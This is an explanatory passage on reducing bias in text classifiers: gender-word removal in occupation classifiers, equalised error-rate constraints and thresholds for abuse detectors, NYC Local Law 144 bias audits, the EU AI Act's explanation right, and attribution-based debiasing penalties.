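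$$\text{Gap}_y=\text{TPR}_{\text{women},y}-\text{TPR}_{\text{men},y}$$

With the gender words' weights set to zero, swapping the gender of a biography no longer changed the model's output. Most occupations still had a gap between real women and real men, so the model was evidently using other words that were distributed differently between their biographies. Some of those words may be stereotypes and others may describe real differences in people's work, but the gap alone is not enough to tell them apart.

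The model had learned its other weights while the gender words were still available, so it might have relied even more on proxies if Chen and colleagues had removed those words before training. Such proxies can be hard to remove. For example, two models still detected weak signs of gender in the recommendation letters that Alexander and colleagues studied, even after the researchers had hidden the words that most clearly indicated it.

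BERT had the same problem when Chen and colleagues trained it on biographies and gender-swapped copies of them. The effect of swapping gender fell to nearly zero for every occupation, but the gaps between real women and men did not shrink significantly. Giving more weight to under-represented combinations of gender and occupation, or removing biographies from over-represented ones, reduced both the effect of swapping and the gaps between real women and men. Combining either method with swapped copies gave the best overall results. Removing biographies lowered accuracy by about 0.7%.

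### Constraining the outcomes

If unequal error rates are the problem, developers can constrain them directly. For two groups *a* and *b*, they look for the model with the lowest task loss that satisfies

$$|\text{FPR}_a-\text{FPR}_b|\le\varepsilon,\qquad |\text{FNR}_a-\text{FNR}_b|\le\varepsilon$$

where ε is the largest gap they will accept. They can build this into training or, more simply, adjust the thresholds for flagging a comment afterwards.

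The invented detector introduced earlier flagged four fewer harmless comments about Christians than about Muslims, but missed four more abusive ones. Suppose a lower threshold for comments about Christians catches four more abusive comments and flags four more harmless ones. Both groups now have the same error rates. The total number of mistakes hasn't changed, but Christians are better protected from abuse, and more harmless comments about them are flagged. In practice, moving one threshold will rarely equalise both the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed abuse.

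This remedy works whether the gap comes from group names, proxies or something else. But the system must know which group each comment is about, and many comments mention several. Using a different threshold for each group also means that the same sentence can be flagged with one group's name and allowed with another's. A classifier may therefore have to fail a swap test to reach equal error rates.

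Developers also have to choose which measure to equalise. Suppose 20% of the comments about one group are abusive and 10% of those about another, and the detector has false positive and false negative rates of 10% for both. It will then flag 26% of the first group's comments and 18% of the second's. Equalising the share of comments flagged would make the error rates unequal.

A classifier with many labels may need stronger fairness constraints for some labels than for others. Jourdan developed a training method that lets developers set the strength separately for each label. In an occupation classifier, they could correct a large gap for surgeons without unnecessarily changing the predictions for teachers.

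Legal requirements also differ in whether they focus on outcomes or explanations. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, focuses on outcomes. The city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires a bias audit to calculate the selection rate for each race, ethnicity and sex category. The audit must also report impact ratios, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Notice of Adoption for NYC Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*. An impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so if a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Neither measure is an error rate, and calculating them doesn't require word weights. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation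 of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not prescribe word attributions or a bias audit based on them, so Wang and colleagues overstate the Act's requirements when they cite it as mandating explanations based on the input.

### Penalising a whole topic

These experiments penalised or removed selected words, most of them names for social groups. Penalising every word about family or violence would be a much stronger intervention, because more of those words are legitimate evidence. Suppose a filter catches 80 out of 100 threats, 50 of them only because of a violent word. If a penalty removes all weight from violent words and the filter learns no substitute, it will catch 30.

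If developers penalise a topic's signed total weight, the model can avoid the penalty by giving "mother" a weight of +0.20 and "wife" a weight of −0.20. Penalising the square of each word's weight prevents this cancellation. Neither penalty covers words outside the topic's word list, so the model may shift its reliance to other words that express the same topic.

For an abuse filter, it makes sense to start with the names of groups and add topic words only if the label's definition gives them no role. Family words might qualify, while violent words usually would not. If the audit finds that "attacked" raises the score more in comments about Muslims than in the same comments about Christians, developers could penalise that difference instead of the word's whole weight:

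$$L_{\text{debias}}=\big(\phi_w(x)-\phi_w(x^{(g')})\big)^2$$

Here φ_w is the attribution of the topic word, and *x*⁽ᵍ′⁾ is the comment with the other group's name. The model could still use "attacked" as evidence of a threat, as long as it gave the word the same weight for both groups. Developers would still have to check missed threats and false alarms for each group on real comments, since the penalty covers only differences that appear when the names change.
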